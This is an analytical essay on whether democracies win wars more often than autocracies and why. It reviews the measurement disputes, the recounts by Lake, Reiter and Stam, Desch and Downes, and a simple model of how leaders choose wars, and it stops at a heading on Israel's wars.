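# Do constrained democracies outperform autocracies in war and strategic rivalry?

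## The question, the two traditions and how the terms are measured

Political scientists disagree about whether democracies do better in war than autocracies and, if they do, whether democratic institutions are the reason. A constrained democracy is a state whose voters choose its leaders in competitive elections and whose legislature, courts, free press and laws limit what those leaders may do. An autocracy is a state whose people cannot remove their leaders through free elections. Some autocrats answer to a party or an officer corps, while others answer to almost no one. The dispute also covers strategic rivalry, the long competition between states that see each other as threats, in peace as well as in war. Examples include the Cold War and the contest between the United States and China.

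For most of Western history, the dominant view was that democracies are at a disadvantage in war and rivalry. The Greek general Thucydides described how democratic Athens lost its war with Sparta, and how its assembly voted for an expedition to Sicily in which the whole force was lost. Alexis de Tocqueville, writing in the 1830s, thought democracies were poor at keeping secrets and sticking to a plan. Desch (2002), in *Democracy and Victory*, places the diplomat George Kennan and the columnist Walter Lippmann in the same tradition, and quotes John F. Kennedy's remark that a democracy facing a system "built primarily for war" starts at a disadvantage. The worry tends to return whenever an autocratic rival looks strong. Reiter (2010), in *A Closer Look at Case Studies on Democracy, Selection Effects, and Victory*, recalls that Westerners feared first that the democracies could not stand up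 to Nazi Germany, and then that the United States would fall short against the Soviet Union, as Athens had against Sparta.

An early version of the optimists' view appears in Herodotus, who wrote that the Athenians fought no better than their neighbors under tyrants and became "best of all by a long shot" once they were rid of them. That view had few academic defenders until the 1990s. Then David Lake, in a 1992 article, and Dan Reiter and Allan Stam, in work that led to their 2002 book *Democracies at War*, found that democracies had been on the winning side in most of the wars they had fought since 1815. Desch, a critic who belongs to neither camp, calls this group "triumphalists" and their opponents "defeatists", and argues that regime type hardly matters for who wins.

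### Three claims that people often confuse

One claim is that democracies win wars more often than autocracies. Comparing their win rates can settle this, apart from disputes over which wars to count and how to classify the regimes.

A stronger claim is that democratic institutions cause the victories. A win rate alone cannot show this. Desch raises the possibility that the correlation is spurious, because whatever makes a state likely to be democratic may also make it likely to win. Wealth would be an obvious candidate. Even a real effect could work in two ways. One is a selection effect: if elected leaders only avoid starting wars they would lose, their states will have a high win rate but no advantage when they are attacked. The other is military effectiveness, which means that democracies get more fighting power out of the same soldiers, weapons and money. That advantage would hold in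 every war, including those they did not choose.

People who argue about current policy often need a further claim, that more checks on a leader would help a country win more often. This does not follow from the other two claims. In the theory that Reiter and Stam favor, leaders avoid bad wars because they fear losing office, and a free press and candid generals help them tell which wars are bad. The theory attributes these advantages to elections and open debate. It does not imply that a country would fight better if it added a veto player, meaning a person or body whose agreement a government needs before it can change policy. Someone could accept the theory and still think that the United States already has too many veto players.

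### How researchers measure a regime

Lake, Reiter and Stam all used the Polity score, which rates states from -10 to 10. The Center for Systemic Peace's *The Polity Project* sorts the scores into autocracies (-10 to -6), a mixed middle group called anocracies (-5 to 5) and democracies (6 and above). The published data cover the larger independent states from 1800 to 2018. Lake tested whether states above the democratic threshold won their wars. Reiter and Stam tested whether the more democratic side won, even if neither side met that threshold.

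Polity's coders give a state up to ten points for democratic features and up to ten for autocratic ones, then subtract the autocratic total from the democratic total. The item with the most weight is how far other bodies restrain the chief executive, which accounts for four of the ten democratic points and three of the ten autocratic ones. An imaginary state that holds open elections among fully competitive parties, then lets the winner rule without limit, scores 3. Another that represses all opposition, but whose ruling party keeps full control over the leader it selects, scores -3. Both fall in the middle group, and a study that sets its cutoff at 6 counts neither as a democracy.

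Most states above the line have both elections and checks, so it is hard to tell from their win rate which of the two helped them. We would need to know that to judge the claim about adding checks.

The newer alternative is V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a project based in Gothenburg that draws on more than 4,200 scholars and country experts and has data back to 1789. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) explains its main indices, which all run from 0 to 1. The Electoral Democracy Index covers free and fair elections, the right to vote, and the freedoms of speech and association that make elections meaningful. The Liberal Component Index covers legislative and judicial checks on the executive, civil liberties and the rule of law. The Liberal Democracy Index combines the two. Because V-Dem also publishes the parts separately, researchers can at least ask about elections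 and checks one at a time.

### Elections without checks, and checks without elections

The founding case, Athens against Sparta, already shows the difference between democracy and constraints on power. Athens was far more democratic than Sparta, but its assembly could launch a war by a vote of the citizens present, with little to stop it. Sparta divided power among two kings, a council of elders and five overseers who served for a year. If Thucydides' history is evidence against any form of government, it may be evidence against popular government with few constraints.

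Polity's coding rules allow for constrained autocrats. *Executive Constraints Concept* (Marshall, Gurr and Jaggers 2017) gives a state the top grade for executive constraint when an "accountability group" has power equal to or greater than the executive's in most areas. This group can be a legislature, a ruling party or a council of nobles, provided that it initiates much of the important legislation or that the leader depends on its support to stay in office. A party-run autocracy can therefore constrain its leader more than some elected governments do, though whether a particular one does must be checked. China's ruling party has enormous reach, yet Nord and colleagues give the country only 0.14 on the liberal component.

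Singapore is a better example. In the same tables it scores 0.43 for electoral democracy, well below any Western European state, but 0.77 for the liberal component. The United States scores 0.75 on that component, a difference within the margins of error. The component covers civil liberties as well as checks, but the gap between Singapore's two scores is too wide to dismiss.

The opposite case is an elected president who decides to use force without giving any veto player a say. In January 2026 American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and took him to the United States for prosecution. President Trump's administration did not consult Congress or seek its approval, according to The Century Foundation (2026), a think tank that rates American democracy.

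Some scholars measure checks separately for this reason. Henisz (2015), in *POLCON_2005 Codebook*, documents an index of political constraints that estimates how hard a country's veto players make it for the government to change policy. The index was first made for research on investment in infrastructure, and a legislature that can block a change in electricity prices may not be able to block an air strike.

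### How researchers measure a war, its starter and its winner

The standard list of wars comes from the Correlates of War project, which J. David Singer and Melvin Small founded. Sarkees's *The COW Typology of War* defines war as sustained combat between organized armed forces that kills at least 1,000 combatants within twelve months. The list starts in 1816 because Singer and Small thought the international system after Napoleon was distinct. The project lists wars between states separately from wars against colonies, rebels and other non-state forces. Most statistics about democracies and victory use only the wars between states, so they leave out a good part of the fighting democratic armies have done.

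In *Inter-state Wars (Version 4.0)*, a state must commit 1,000 troops or suffer 100 battle deaths to count as a participant (Sarkees, 2023). This threshold is low, so a democracy that sends a brigade to a winning coalition gets the same "winner" code as the ally that did most of the fighting.

The codebook records whether each state initiated the war. Researchers usually want to distinguish three roles. The initiator starts the war, the target is the state it attacks, and a joiner enters later. In the First World War, Austria-Hungary attacked Serbia, and the United States joined almost three years later. The distinction matters here because a theory about how leaders choose their wars makes its clearest predictions about initiators. It predicts less about targets, which had no choice. Joiners could see how the war was going before they entered.

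Coders choose among eight outcome codes: winner, loser, compromise, stalemate, a war still going on, a conflict that drops below the level of war, a state that changes sides, and a war that turns into one of another type. They use the last code when a different party takes over the bulk of the fighting, so an invasion that succeeds and then becomes an insurgency can appear as two wars on separate lists.

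Reiter says that researchers usually define the winner as the side that better achieved its military goals by the end of the fighting, and defends this definition against critics who would ask whether the war did the state any lasting good. Historians can agree on who held the ground, but they agree much less on long-term benefit, and their verdict may depend on when they make it. Some Israelis see the victory of 1967 as a triumph, while others see it as the origin of the occupation. Reiter adds that the stricter test would not obviously hurt the democracies' record, since Germany's conquest of France in 1940 and Iraq's of Kuwait in 1990 would also become defeats for autocracies. That seems right, but the standard data still do not measure whether democracies get what they want out of war.

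The codings are also disputed. Reiter, Stam and Horowitz (2016), in *A Revised Look at Interstate Wars, 1816–2007*, applied the project's rules to its 95 wars between states and concluded that more than 30 percent needed a correction to the participants, the initiator, the outcome or the conflict's classification as a war. With so few wars, a few changes can noticeably shift a percentage. The data also omit Russia's invasion of Ukraine, because the main file on the Correlates of War Project's *COW War Data, 1816* page ends in 2007 and a companion file that pairs opposing states ends in 2010.

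### How the ratings now score the United States

Any present-day comparison with China or Russia depends on what kind of state the United States is, and its democracy ratings fell sharply in 2025. Nord and colleagues score it at 0.57 on the Liberal Democracy Index for that year, down from 0.75 in 2024, and rank it 51st of 179 countries. They now class it as an electoral democracy rather than a liberal one. The largest fall was in the legislature's constraints on the executive, from 0.86 to 0.61, the lowest level in over a century. Judicial constraints fell less, from 0.90 to 0.84. V-Dem's experts rate the conduct of elections only in election years, so the 2025 figures carry over the favorable ratings from 2024. The next elections to be rated are the midterms of November 2026.

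Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators criticize parts of the report in a commentary printed with it. They call the cut-offs between its categories arbitrary and some of its language inflated. But they do not dispute the American numbers, and they describe the drop as the largest one-year drop in the country's history.

Other raters report a milder decline. The Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America's democracy* lists a score of 81 out of 100 from Freedom House, which still classes the United States as free, and 7.65 out of 10 from the Economist Intelligence Unit, which calls it a "flawed democracy".

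Polity is the outlier, because the Center for Systemic Peace, in a notice on its website, scores the United States at 0 as of January 20, 2025, which makes it an anocracy. The score was 5 at the end of 2020 and 8 in 2021. The Center still codes American elections as competitive but gives the president "Unlimited Executive Authority". By Polity's weights, that judgment accounts for seven of the eight points lost since 2021. "Unlimited" looks too strong, since the Supreme Court ruled against the president's tariffs in early 2026, although Nord and colleagues note that the president then imposed a new 10 percent tariff under a different law. Polity lost its main funding in 2020 and has put its regular updates on hold, which is why Pew Research Center leaves it out of its charts.

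The choice of dataset affects how the United States is classified. Taken at face value, Polity's score would make any war the United States starts now a war started by an anocracy, and a comparison with China would no longer be between a democracy and an autocracy. V-Dem's scores preserve that contrast, with the United States at 0.57 and China at 0.04. But the United States scored 0.85 in 2015, so V-Dem's data also make it a weaker example of constrained democracy in 2025 than it was a decade earlier, and its checks have weakened most.

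### The proposed causes

Researchers have suggested many ways institutions might affect the result. Leaders whom voters can remove may choose their wars more carefully. Open debate may give them better information, while veto players may slow their decisions. Democracies may borrow, tax and mobilize their people and industry more easily. Their soldiers may fight better, or their armies may suffer less from coup-proofing, which means organizing an army to prevent a coup, often in ways that weaken its ability to fight. Democracies may also attract more allies and make threats that rivals believe. Their voters may give up on a long war sooner than an autocrat would, or may stand by a war they helped choose.

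## How often democracies have won, and how recounts change the figure

The modern argument began with Lake's *Powerful Pacifists* (1992), which examined the wars since 1815 on the Correlates of War list that involved a state with a Polity score of 6 or more. It found that democracies had won about four wars for every one they lost. Because several states often fight on the same side, Lake treated each state in each war as a separate case, for a total of 121. He then used a logit model, a standard method for analyzing yes-or-no outcomes, to estimate how a state's odds of winning changed with two factors, how democratic it was and whether it had started the war. Desch calculated from that model that a state that moved from a score of 5 to a score of 10 would more than double its odds of winning.

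Lake's explanation was economic. Rulers use the state to extract income for themselves, which economists call rent seeking, and this gives them a reason to expand. Citizens of a democracy can restrain their rulers more easily than citizens of an autocracy can. He therefore expected democracies to fight fewer wars of expansion, put more resources into security, enjoy more public support and form overwhelming coalitions against expansionist autocracies.

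His model left out most of the military factors that could affect a war's outcome. In *Democracy, War Initiation, and Victory*, Reiter and Stam (1998) added each side's material strength, its strategy and the terrain, and analyzed the wars between states from 1816 to 1982 with a probit model, which is similar to logit. They also separated initiators from targets, since a selection effect should help only initiators, while greater military effectiveness should help both. Democracies were more likely to win in both roles, though the result was stronger for initiators.

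In *Democracies at War* (2002), Reiter and Stam reported that democracies had won more than three quarters of their wars. The data cover 197 cases up to 1990, only 34 of which involve democracies. According to the summary in Galbraith, Priest and Purcell's *Economic Equality and Victory in War* (2006), democracies won 14 of the 15 wars they started (93 percent) and 12 of the other 19 (63 percent), for a total of 26 wins. Dictatorships won 60 percent of the wars they started and 34 percent of the rest. Regimes in between won 58 and 40 percent.

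Initiators of every kind do well because they choose the moment and the opponent, so comparing democracies with dictatorships in the same role is more useful than the 93 percent that gets most of the attention. Democracies were 33 points ahead as initiators and 29 points ahead otherwise. The fullest version of Reiter and Stam's model, which Desch reproduces, gives a similar result after controlling for the state's own capabilities, its allies' capabilities, troop quality, terrain and several combinations of strategies. Each extra Polity point adds 0.068 to an initiator's total and 0.064 to a target's, a gap far smaller than the standard error of either number (about 0.03). These data therefore make it hard to argue that careful choice of wars fully explains democracies' success. Either democracies have some advantage even in wars they did not start, or some of the states in those 19 cases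 had a choice about fighting.

Desch calculates how much a small change in each factor in the same model shifts the chance of winning, and finds that democracy has one of the smallest effects. This result depends heavily on the units, because one Polity point is only a twentieth of the distance between the most autocratic regime and the most democratic. If an initiator had an even chance of winning, ten more points would raise that chance to about 75 percent, and twenty more would raise it to about 91 percent.

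### Desch's recount and his six objections

Desch repeated both counts with the newest data he had. Using Lake's method, he found 31 wars that involved a democracy. Three were draws: Korea, the War of Attrition between Israel and Egypt in 1969–70, and Lebanon in 1982. Democracies won 23 of the remaining 28, or 82 percent. Their defeats include India's war with China in 1962 and the American war in Vietnam. He then applied Reiter and Stam's looser test, whether the more democratic side won, to a list of 75 wars. He excluded 24 because the war was a draw or still going on, or because the two sides had the same democracy score or no score. The more democratic side won 36 of the other 51, or 71 percent.

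Desch agrees that democracies usually won, but he doubts that the list can be used to explain why, and he has six objections to it.

Some entries combine wars that were separate. In others, a democracy was on the winning side but an autocratic ally supplied most of the strength. He calls an alliance "mixed" if its democratic member had less than half the power in two of three categories, such as iron and steel production, troops and population. Other wars were gross mismatches, in which one side had an advantage of more than two to one on two of those measures. He also disputes how some wars are coded. Reiter and Stam credit Israel with victories in the War of Attrition and in Lebanon, but most analysts, including the original compilers of the Correlates of War, regard both as draws.

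His fifth objection concerns wars in which one side cared much more about the result. Israel did well in 1948 and 1967, when its survival was at stake, and badly in Lebanon, where it was not. Finally, many of the winners counted in the 71 percent figure were not democracies by any normal standard. Japan was the more democratic side when it beat China in 1895 and Russia in 1905, but its score was below 6.

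Once he applies all this, 21 of the 75 wars remain as fair tests, and the more democratic side won 12 of them (57 percent). One of his footnotes counts the Central American war of 1885 as another win for the more democratic side, though his appendix does not, and including it would make the total 13 of 21. Nine of the fair tests involve a clear democracy. The democracies lost three: the First World War up to 1917, the Battle of France, and India against China. They won six: Poland against Soviet Russia in 1920, the Football War between El Salvador and Honduras in 1969, the Falklands, and three of Israel's wars.

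Reiter and Stam replied in a 2003 exchange with Desch that throwing out so many cases had skewed his results. His own statistics show what the cut did. He first fitted the simplest possible model to their 197 cases, with the democracy score as the only factor:

chance of winning = Φ(0.141 + 0.036 × democracy score)

Here Φ is the function that turns a probit total into a probability. The formula gives the most democratic states a 69 percent chance of winning and the most autocratic ones 41 percent. He then corrected the codings he disputes, kept only the fair tests and fitted the model again. The effect of democracy was no longer statistically significant, meaning that chance alone could easily have produced it. But the coefficient on the democracy score barely changed, from 0.0359 to 0.0364, and the predicted gap between the two extremes shrank only from 28 percentage points to 27. The number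 of cases fell much more, from 197 to 34, which more than doubled the standard error. Those 34 cases are too few to show whether democracy makes a difference.

Lake replied in the same exchange that the design does not test the theory fairly, and there is good reason to agree. If elected leaders pick weak opponents, many of their wars will be mismatches. If democracies form overwhelming coalitions, as Lake predicted in 1992, many of their victories will be shared with powerful allies, some of them autocratic. Desch's rules would exclude the evidence for both ideas. He would count a mismatch if someone could prove that regime type caused it, but that is hard to prove for each war separately.

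His rules make more sense for the claim about military effectiveness. A state that outproduces its enemy many times over may win without fighting well, so its victory is little evidence of how good its soldiers or officers are. The objection about unequal interests seems to me the weakest of the six in practice, because one can always say after a defeat that the loser cared less.

Ajin Choi, the third critic in the exchange, disputed Desch's conclusion that democratic allies were no more likely than others to be on the winning side. Choi presented evidence that they were more likely, and attributed this to the veto players and openness of democratic governments.

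### The Second World War as one war and as three

A single entry on the list can require a lot of judgment. The Second World War is a victory for the democracies if it is counted as one war from 1939 to 1945, but Desch thinks it was at least three wars.

In the Battle of France, in May and June 1940, Germany defeated France, Belgium and the Netherlands and drove Britain off the continent. It had slightly fewer resources than its opponents, with 0.8 times their iron and steel production, 0.9 times their troops and 0.8 times their population. The defeat counts against the view that democracies fight better, because a German advantage in resources cannot explain it.

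The democracies were on the winning side in the European war from June 1941 to May 1945, but the Soviet Union did most of the fighting. Roughly 85 percent of the German army served on the eastern front for most of that war, and about 75 percent of German casualties occurred there. The Allies also had 3.8 times the Axis's iron and steel, 1.7 times its troops and about 2.5 times its population. In the Pacific the two sides had similar numbers of troops, but the Allies produced 13 times as much iron and steel and had ten times as many people. Under Desch's rules, France in 1940 counts as a fair test, which the democracies failed, and the later victories in Europe and the Pacific are excluded.

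These changes have little effect on the overall rate. If the one victory becomes two victories and a defeat, the democracies' record goes from 23 of 28 (82 percent) to 24 of 30 (80 percent). If the two victories are then excluded as unfair, it is 22 of 28 (79 percent). The recoding matters more for explaining why democracies win, since it replaces the most famous example of democracies beating a formidable autocracy with a defeat.

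The three-way split has a gap too, because it skips the year between the fall of France and the invasion of the Soviet Union, when Britain lost Greece and Crete but Germany failed to force it out of the war. If France's collapse is listed as a separate defeat, Britain's survival ought to have some entry as well.

Reiter and Stam had already split World War II into several entries in their data. They credited the United States and Britain with separate victories over Germany, and Germany with separate victories over Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark and France. They also recorded two Israeli victories in 1973, one over Egypt and one over Syria. Desch objects to some of these entries but acknowledges that the German ones partly offset the tilt toward the democracies.

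### How much 28 wars can tell us

Twenty-eight wars are not many. One way to see this is to treat them as a sample of how democracies tend to do, and to ask which underlying win rates could plausibly have produced 23 victories. The usual 95 percent interval runs from about 64 to 92 percent. The same calculation for the other counts gives these ranges:

| Count | Wins | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
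| Wars with a democracy, without draws | 23 of 28 | 82% | 64–92% |
| The same wars, with draws as non-wins | 23 of 31 | 74% | 57–86% |
| More democratic side, without draws | 36 of 51 | 71% | 57–81% |
| Democratic initiators | 14 of 15 | 93% | 70–99% |
| Democracies that did not start the war | 12 of 19 | 63% | 41–81% |
| Desch's fair tests, more democratic side | 12 of 21 | 57% | 37–76% |
| Desch's fair tests with a clear democracy | 6 of 9 | 67% | 35–88% |

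The top three intervals all lie above 50 percent, so luck is a poor explanation for the basic record. In Desch's strictest count, which is limited to fair tests, democracies won six of nine. That result would not be surprising whether democracies generally won half their wars or 82 percent of them, so it cannot be used to decide between Desch's view and the one he is attacking.

The difference between initiators and other democracies is also less certain than it looks. Initiators won 14 of 15 wars and other democracies won 12 of 19, but a gap at least that large would occur about one time in twenty even if initiating had no relation to winning. Recoding Lebanon in 1982 as a draw, and so as a non-win, would lower the initiators' record from 93 to 87 percent.

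These intervals are probably too narrow, because they are calculated as if each war were independent of the others. The 197 cases in Reiter and Stam's data come from only 66 countries. Desch points out that Britain, Israel and the United States account for about 56 percent of the cases with a Polity score of 9 or 10, and for 75 percent of the victories in that group. Israel fought several of its wars against the same neighbors within a single generation. If the models omit something about those three countries that helped them win, it could explain a large part of the advantage attributed to democracy.

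Even a recount covers only the wars that happened, so it misses the wars that leaders avoided, where careful choice has most of its effect. In *War Initiators and War Winners*, Reed and Clark (2000) ask whether a study that ignores how states get into wars will misjudge how well they fight. In principle it could, because a country that fights only weak opponents will look stronger than it is unless the researcher has measured the opponents' weakness very well.

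### Draws and joiners

Reiter and Stam left out draws because their model allowed only two outcomes, victory and defeat. They also classified every state as either an initiator or a target. In *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies?*, Downes (2009) included draws and put joiners (states that entered a war already under way) in a separate category. With draws included, neither democratic initiators nor democratic targets were significantly more likely to win.

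Counting joiners as targets changes what the result for targets means. The United States entered the First World War late and had more time to decide whether to fight than most initiators do. If it is counted as a target, its victory looks like evidence that democracies do well when attacked.

Whether a draw should count against democracies depends on the claim. It should count against the plain claim that democracies win more wars. But Reiter and Stam's book argues that elected leaders are especially unwilling to risk decisive defeat, and that democracies will settle for a compromise when a war drags on. A few draws fit that argument well. They fit less well with the book's other argument, that elected leaders start wars only when they are very confident of winning. Downes cites Vietnam against this second argument because he thinks officials expected a stalemate and escalated anyway. Vietnam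 also complicates the statistics, because Downes treats it as one of the missing draws, while Desch counts it as a defeat.

Reiter, Stam and Downes continued the dispute a few months later in *Another Skirmish in the Battle over Democracies and War* (2009). The following year, Reiter wrote that Vietnam was perhaps the exception that proves the rule, and described the statistical support for his theory as impressive. Some of the support he cites comes from studies of international crises, most of which end without a war. These studies also found democratic initiators especially likely to get their way. Downes does not claim that wars like Vietnam are common.

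Democracies still won 74 percent of the time on Desch's list with draws included, so their advantage remains. But Downes has shown that its statistical significance depends on how draws are treated, which makes the finding less robust. A reasonable researcher could make that choice either way.

### Wealth, safe borders and the size of the United States

None of these recounts deals with the possibility that something else makes countries both democratic and successful in war. Desch lists conditions that scholars think help democracy take root, including wealth, education, strong institutions, secure borders, strong allies and weak enemies. Each of these would also help a country win wars. A rich island with a good navy, for example, could hold free elections and win many wars without the elections contributing to the victories.

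He proposes testing whether underlying conditions explain who wins. If they do, a country's record should stay about the same after it becomes democratic, and countries with different conditions should have different records. Britain won 35 of its 43 wars since 1648 (81 percent) and 8 of its 9 on the Correlates of War list (89 percent). France won 18 of 31 since 1648 (58 percent) and 9 of 16 on the list (56 percent). These records fit the pattern, since Britain is surrounded by water and France has had strong neighbors on its land borders.

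But two countries are a weak test, and the longer period includes the wars of the shorter one. Britain is also a doubtful example of a country that was "predemocratic" until the nineteenth century. Few of its people could vote, but from 1689 its kings needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes and keep an army in peacetime. Someone who thinks constraints on rulers win wars could claim Britain's early record as evidence.

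Henderson and Bayer (2013), in *Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets*, tested the common-cause argument across all wars between states by analysing wealth, democracy and military capabilities together. All three made victory more likely, with capabilities having the largest effect, followed by wealth and then democracy. So wealth does not fully explain the democratic advantage, though it seems to matter more than democracy. Whether non-Western democracies had an advantage at all depended on whether Henderson and Bayer classed Israel as Western or non-Western.

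It is not clear that researchers should control for wealth. If democracy helps make a country rich, some of wealth's effect in war is an indirect effect of democracy, and holding wealth constant removes that effect from the estimate. Reiter and Stam considered whether democracies win because they are generally richer or better at extracting resources from their economies, and rejected both explanations. Their finding is compatible with Henderson and Bayer's result, because wealth can help states win wars without being the reason that democracies win theirs.

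Other possible explanations have less evidence behind them. Galbraith and colleagues suggest economic equality, which might improve an army's morale and loyalty. They compared pay inequality in 31 pairs of opponents from 1963 on, and the more equal country won in 23. Unlike the democratic theory, their measure also applies to wars between two autocracies. When a democracy was involved, however, regime type predicted the winner more reliably than equality did.

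Desch also wonders whether the real difference is between stable and unstable regimes. Reiter and Stam had suggested that very democratic and very autocratic states both do well, while those in the middle tend to lose. Middling regimes are often in transition, so their problem may be instability. However, the raw win rates show little sign of this pattern, since the middle group won about as often as the dictatorships. In *Place Over Politics*, Sutton (2018) proposes replacing regime type as the main explanation with how well a state's capabilities and strategy suit the terrain.

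The historian Azar Gat argues in *War in Human Civilization* (2006) that the democracies would probably have lost the twentieth century's major conflicts without the United States, which was huge, politically united and an ocean away from the other great powers. On this view, their success owed more to the accident that one democracy was the size of a continent than to anything democracies have in common.

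The democracies' win rate does not depend on the United States, which fought in seven of the 28 decided wars on Desch's list and won six. Without those seven, demococracies still won 17 of 21, or 81 percent. But this does not really answer Gat, because a win rate gives the Falklands War the same weight as the Second World War. If Germany had won both world wars, the democracies' record on the list would still be 21 of 28, or 75 percent, even though few democracies might have survived.

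It may have been no accident that the United States twice entered on the democracies' side, as a defender of the democratic theory could argue. But Reiter and Stam give this defense little support, since they found that a sense of democratic community does not explain why democracies win. Gat's argument also depends on a counterfactual that nobody can test, but it is still a useful warning for anyone applying the historical average to a rivalry with China. For most of the past century, the strongest democracy was also by far the world's largest industrial economy, and the average includes any advantage that gave the democracies.

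### Newer lists and finer measures

The revised war list by Reiter and colleagues addresses Desch's complaint about lumping wars together by breaking the world wars and other large wars into their component parts. It records which states each participant fought, who started each fight and how it ended, so it can count France's defeat in 1940 as well as the later Allied victory. The list cannot settle whether a war between mismatched opponents is a fair test, and the number of wars between democracies and autocracies is still limited.

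Researchers have also begun to ask when democracies' advantage holds. *Democratic victory and war duration* (2025) starts from the observation that democracies are less likely to win the longer a war lasts.

The older work has a larger gap in how it measures regimes, since a single Polity score cannot show whether elections or checks accounted for the results. *The Budgetary Origins of Fiscal Military Prowess*, a post on the historical political economy blog Broadstreet, reports an analysis that separates the two. It distinguishes autocracies with regular state budgets from those without, and looks at the extension of voting rights separately.

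Democracies were much more careful about which wars they entered than autocracies without regular budgets, and much better at fighting them. Their lead over autocracies with regular budgets was smaller. Giving more people the vote had no discernible effect on who won. If that is right, much of democracies' advantage in the historical record came from regular budgets, which autocracies could also adopt, and many did.

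## Whether leaders who can be voted out choose their wars better

Reiter and Stam's preferred explanation for the democracies' record is that elected leaders start wars only when they are very likely to win. This selectiveness could give democracies a high win rate even if their armies fought no better than others.

Suppose that a leader gains B from a victory and pays a personal cost D for a defeat, while staying at peace costs nothing. If p is the chance of winning, the expected gain from attacking is p × B and the expected loss is (1 − p) × D. The leader attacks when the gain is larger than the loss, which works out as:

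attack if p > D / (B + D)

Suppose an elected leader and an autocrat both value victory at 1. Voters would punish the elected leader severely for a defeat, so that leader's D is 4. The autocrat would probably survive one in office, so the autocrat's D is 1. The elected leader will fight only if the chance of winning is above 0.8, and the autocrat only if it is above 0.5. If every value of p comes up equally often, the elected leader enters wars with an 80 to 100 percent chance of victory and wins 90 percent of them. The autocrat enters wars with a 50 to 100 percent chance and wins 75 percent, even though neither side fights better than the other.

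A higher win rate doesn't necessarily mean better choices. Out of 100 opportunities for war, the elected leader attacks 20 times and wins 18. The autocrat attacks 50 times and wins 37 or 38, with about six times as many defeats. Which leader serves the country better depends on how much a defeat would harm the country, but D measures only the harm to the leader.

The rule also predicts a smaller gap in win rates between autocrats and elected leaders when their countries are strong. If a country is so powerful that its chance of winning never falls below 60 percent, an autocrat attacks every time and wins 80 percent of the wars, only ten points behind an elected leader.

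In *H-Diplo/ISSF Exchange on Democracy and Victory* (Ball, Reiter and colleagues, 2011), Reiter defends this theory against Desch and Downes. He cites studies which found that democracies become more likely to start a conflict as the balance of power shifts in their favor. The theory predicts this pattern, which is more direct evidence than a win rate. But under this theory, elected leaders are choosier than autocrats only if they have more to lose from defeat, and that premise is harder to establish than it sounds.

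### What a defeat costs the leader

Reiter argues that an autocrat who loses a war can use repression to stay in office, and the Middle East offers some support for this. Gamal Abdel Nasser remained Egypt's leader after the defeats of 1956 and 1967, King Hussein kept his throne in Jordan after 1967, and Hafez al-Assad stayed in power in Syria after the defeats of 1973 and 1982. In Israel, by contrast, Prime Minister Golda Meir and Defense Minister Moshe Dayan resigned over their errors in the 1973 war, even though Reiter and Stam count it as an Israeli victory.

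However, D depends on both how much a defeat raises the chance of losing office and what happens to a leader who loses it. Voters may be quicker to remove a leader than a dictator's rivals are, but a prime minister who loses office usually goes home, while a dictator ousted in a coup may be exiled, imprisoned or killed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that defeat raises an elected leader's risk of losing office by 40 percentage points and that the harm to that leader from losing office is 5. D is then 0.4 × 5, or 2. If defeat raises an autocrat's risk by only 10 points but the harm is 30, D is 3, and the autocrat should be more careful.

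Both sides of the exchange cite the same 2008 article by the political scientist Hein Goemans, which found that defeat did not make leaders more likely to lose office by regular means, such as an election. In earlier work with Giacomo Chiozza, Goemans had found that neither victory nor defeat systematically affected whether democratic leaders kept their jobs. Downes takes this as evidence against the theory, which expects voters to punish leaders for defeat.

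Reiter points to another result in the 2008 article, that elected leaders who lose wars are more likely to be removed illegally and so to face death, prison or exile. Downes replies that the theory does not cover coups against elected leaders. It assumes that these leaders are careful because voters have a regular, peaceful way to remove them. Downes's argument is stronger here, because autocrats fear coups too. Both sides can quote Goemans, who writes in the article that his findings "throw doubt on" a straightforward application of the theory and, a few pages later, that they lend it some empirical support.

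If leaders who expect punishment avoid risky wars, most of the defeats that any test of this kind can examine will belong to leaders who had less to fear. Defeat could then appear not to harm elected leaders in general, even if the fear of it had kept many of them out of wars. The lack of observed electoral punishment therefore weakens the premise but does not refute it.

The political scientist Jessica Weeks argues that leaders in several kinds of autocracy are also accountable, because people inside the regime can remove them, and that this makes them cautious about crises and wars. Her book *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012) distinguishes regimes in which a civilian party elite can hold the leader to account from military juntas and personal dictatorships. In juntas, the leader answers to officers, who are more willing to use force, while in personal dictatorships no one can hold the leader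 to account. Regimes with a powerful civilian elite started conflicts no more readily than democracies did.

Officers in a military regime can remove a leader quickly after a defeat. Argentina's Leopoldo Galtieri lost power within days of the surrender in the Falklands in 1982, faster than most electorates could have removed him. That risk did not prevent the invasion, which fits Weeks's view that an audience of officers restrains leaders from war less than a civilian audience does.

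If Weeks is right, leaders are more careful about war when somebody can remove them, whether or not the country is a democracy. This would include the leaders of some party-run autocracies. In a rivalry with China, it would then matter a good deal whether senior party officials can still restrain or replace the country's leader.

### When staying out is the risky choice

The rule so far assumes that a leader loses nothing by declining to fight. Downes's main objection concerns cases where that is false. Reiter and Stam allow that an elected leader might go to war because victory looks likely, because voters support the cause, or because war fever among the public forces a leader who would rather stay out. Downes argues that these reasons can conflict, since a popular war may be unwinnable. If the theory accepts either likely victory or popular support as a reason for fighting, it is hard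 to say what evidence would count against it.

Adding one term to the rule shows what is at stake. Let C be the political cost of staying out. The leader now attacks if:

p > (D − C) / (B + D)

With B = 1 and D = 4 as before, a C of 1 lowers the elected leader's threshold from 0.8 to 0.6, and a C of 3 lowers it to 0.2. With a threshold of 0.2, the leader would win only 60 percent of the wars, compared with 75 percent for the autocrat. If C reaches 4, the leader will fight at any odds. Fear of the voters makes leaders careful when the voters would forgive them for staying at peace, but it can make them reckless otherwise.

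Reiter denies that there is any contradiction. He and Stam wrote in their book that leaders feel pressure both to have public support at the outset and to get a good result, and that the balance between the two probably changes over time. Leaders care about both because an unpopular policy or a bad result can make them lose office, or make their party lose seats at the next election. Reiter suggests looking for cases in which the two pressures conflict and counting how often each prevails. That would be a fair test, but in proposing it he concedes that fear of the voters does not by itself predict careful choices.

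Both critics add that leaders can change what the public wants. If a president can talk a country into a war, the need for public consent constrains the president little. Reiter answers that leaders may mislead people about the stakes, but that his critics have found no case of a leader knowingly persuading the public that the odds of victory were better than they were. Leaders avoid this because they would suffer for it if the war went badly. The distinction is useful but only partly reassuring, because exaggerating a threat raises C in the rule for everyone involved, which lowers the odds at which war looks acceptable.

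### Israel's wars of 1956, 1967 and 1982

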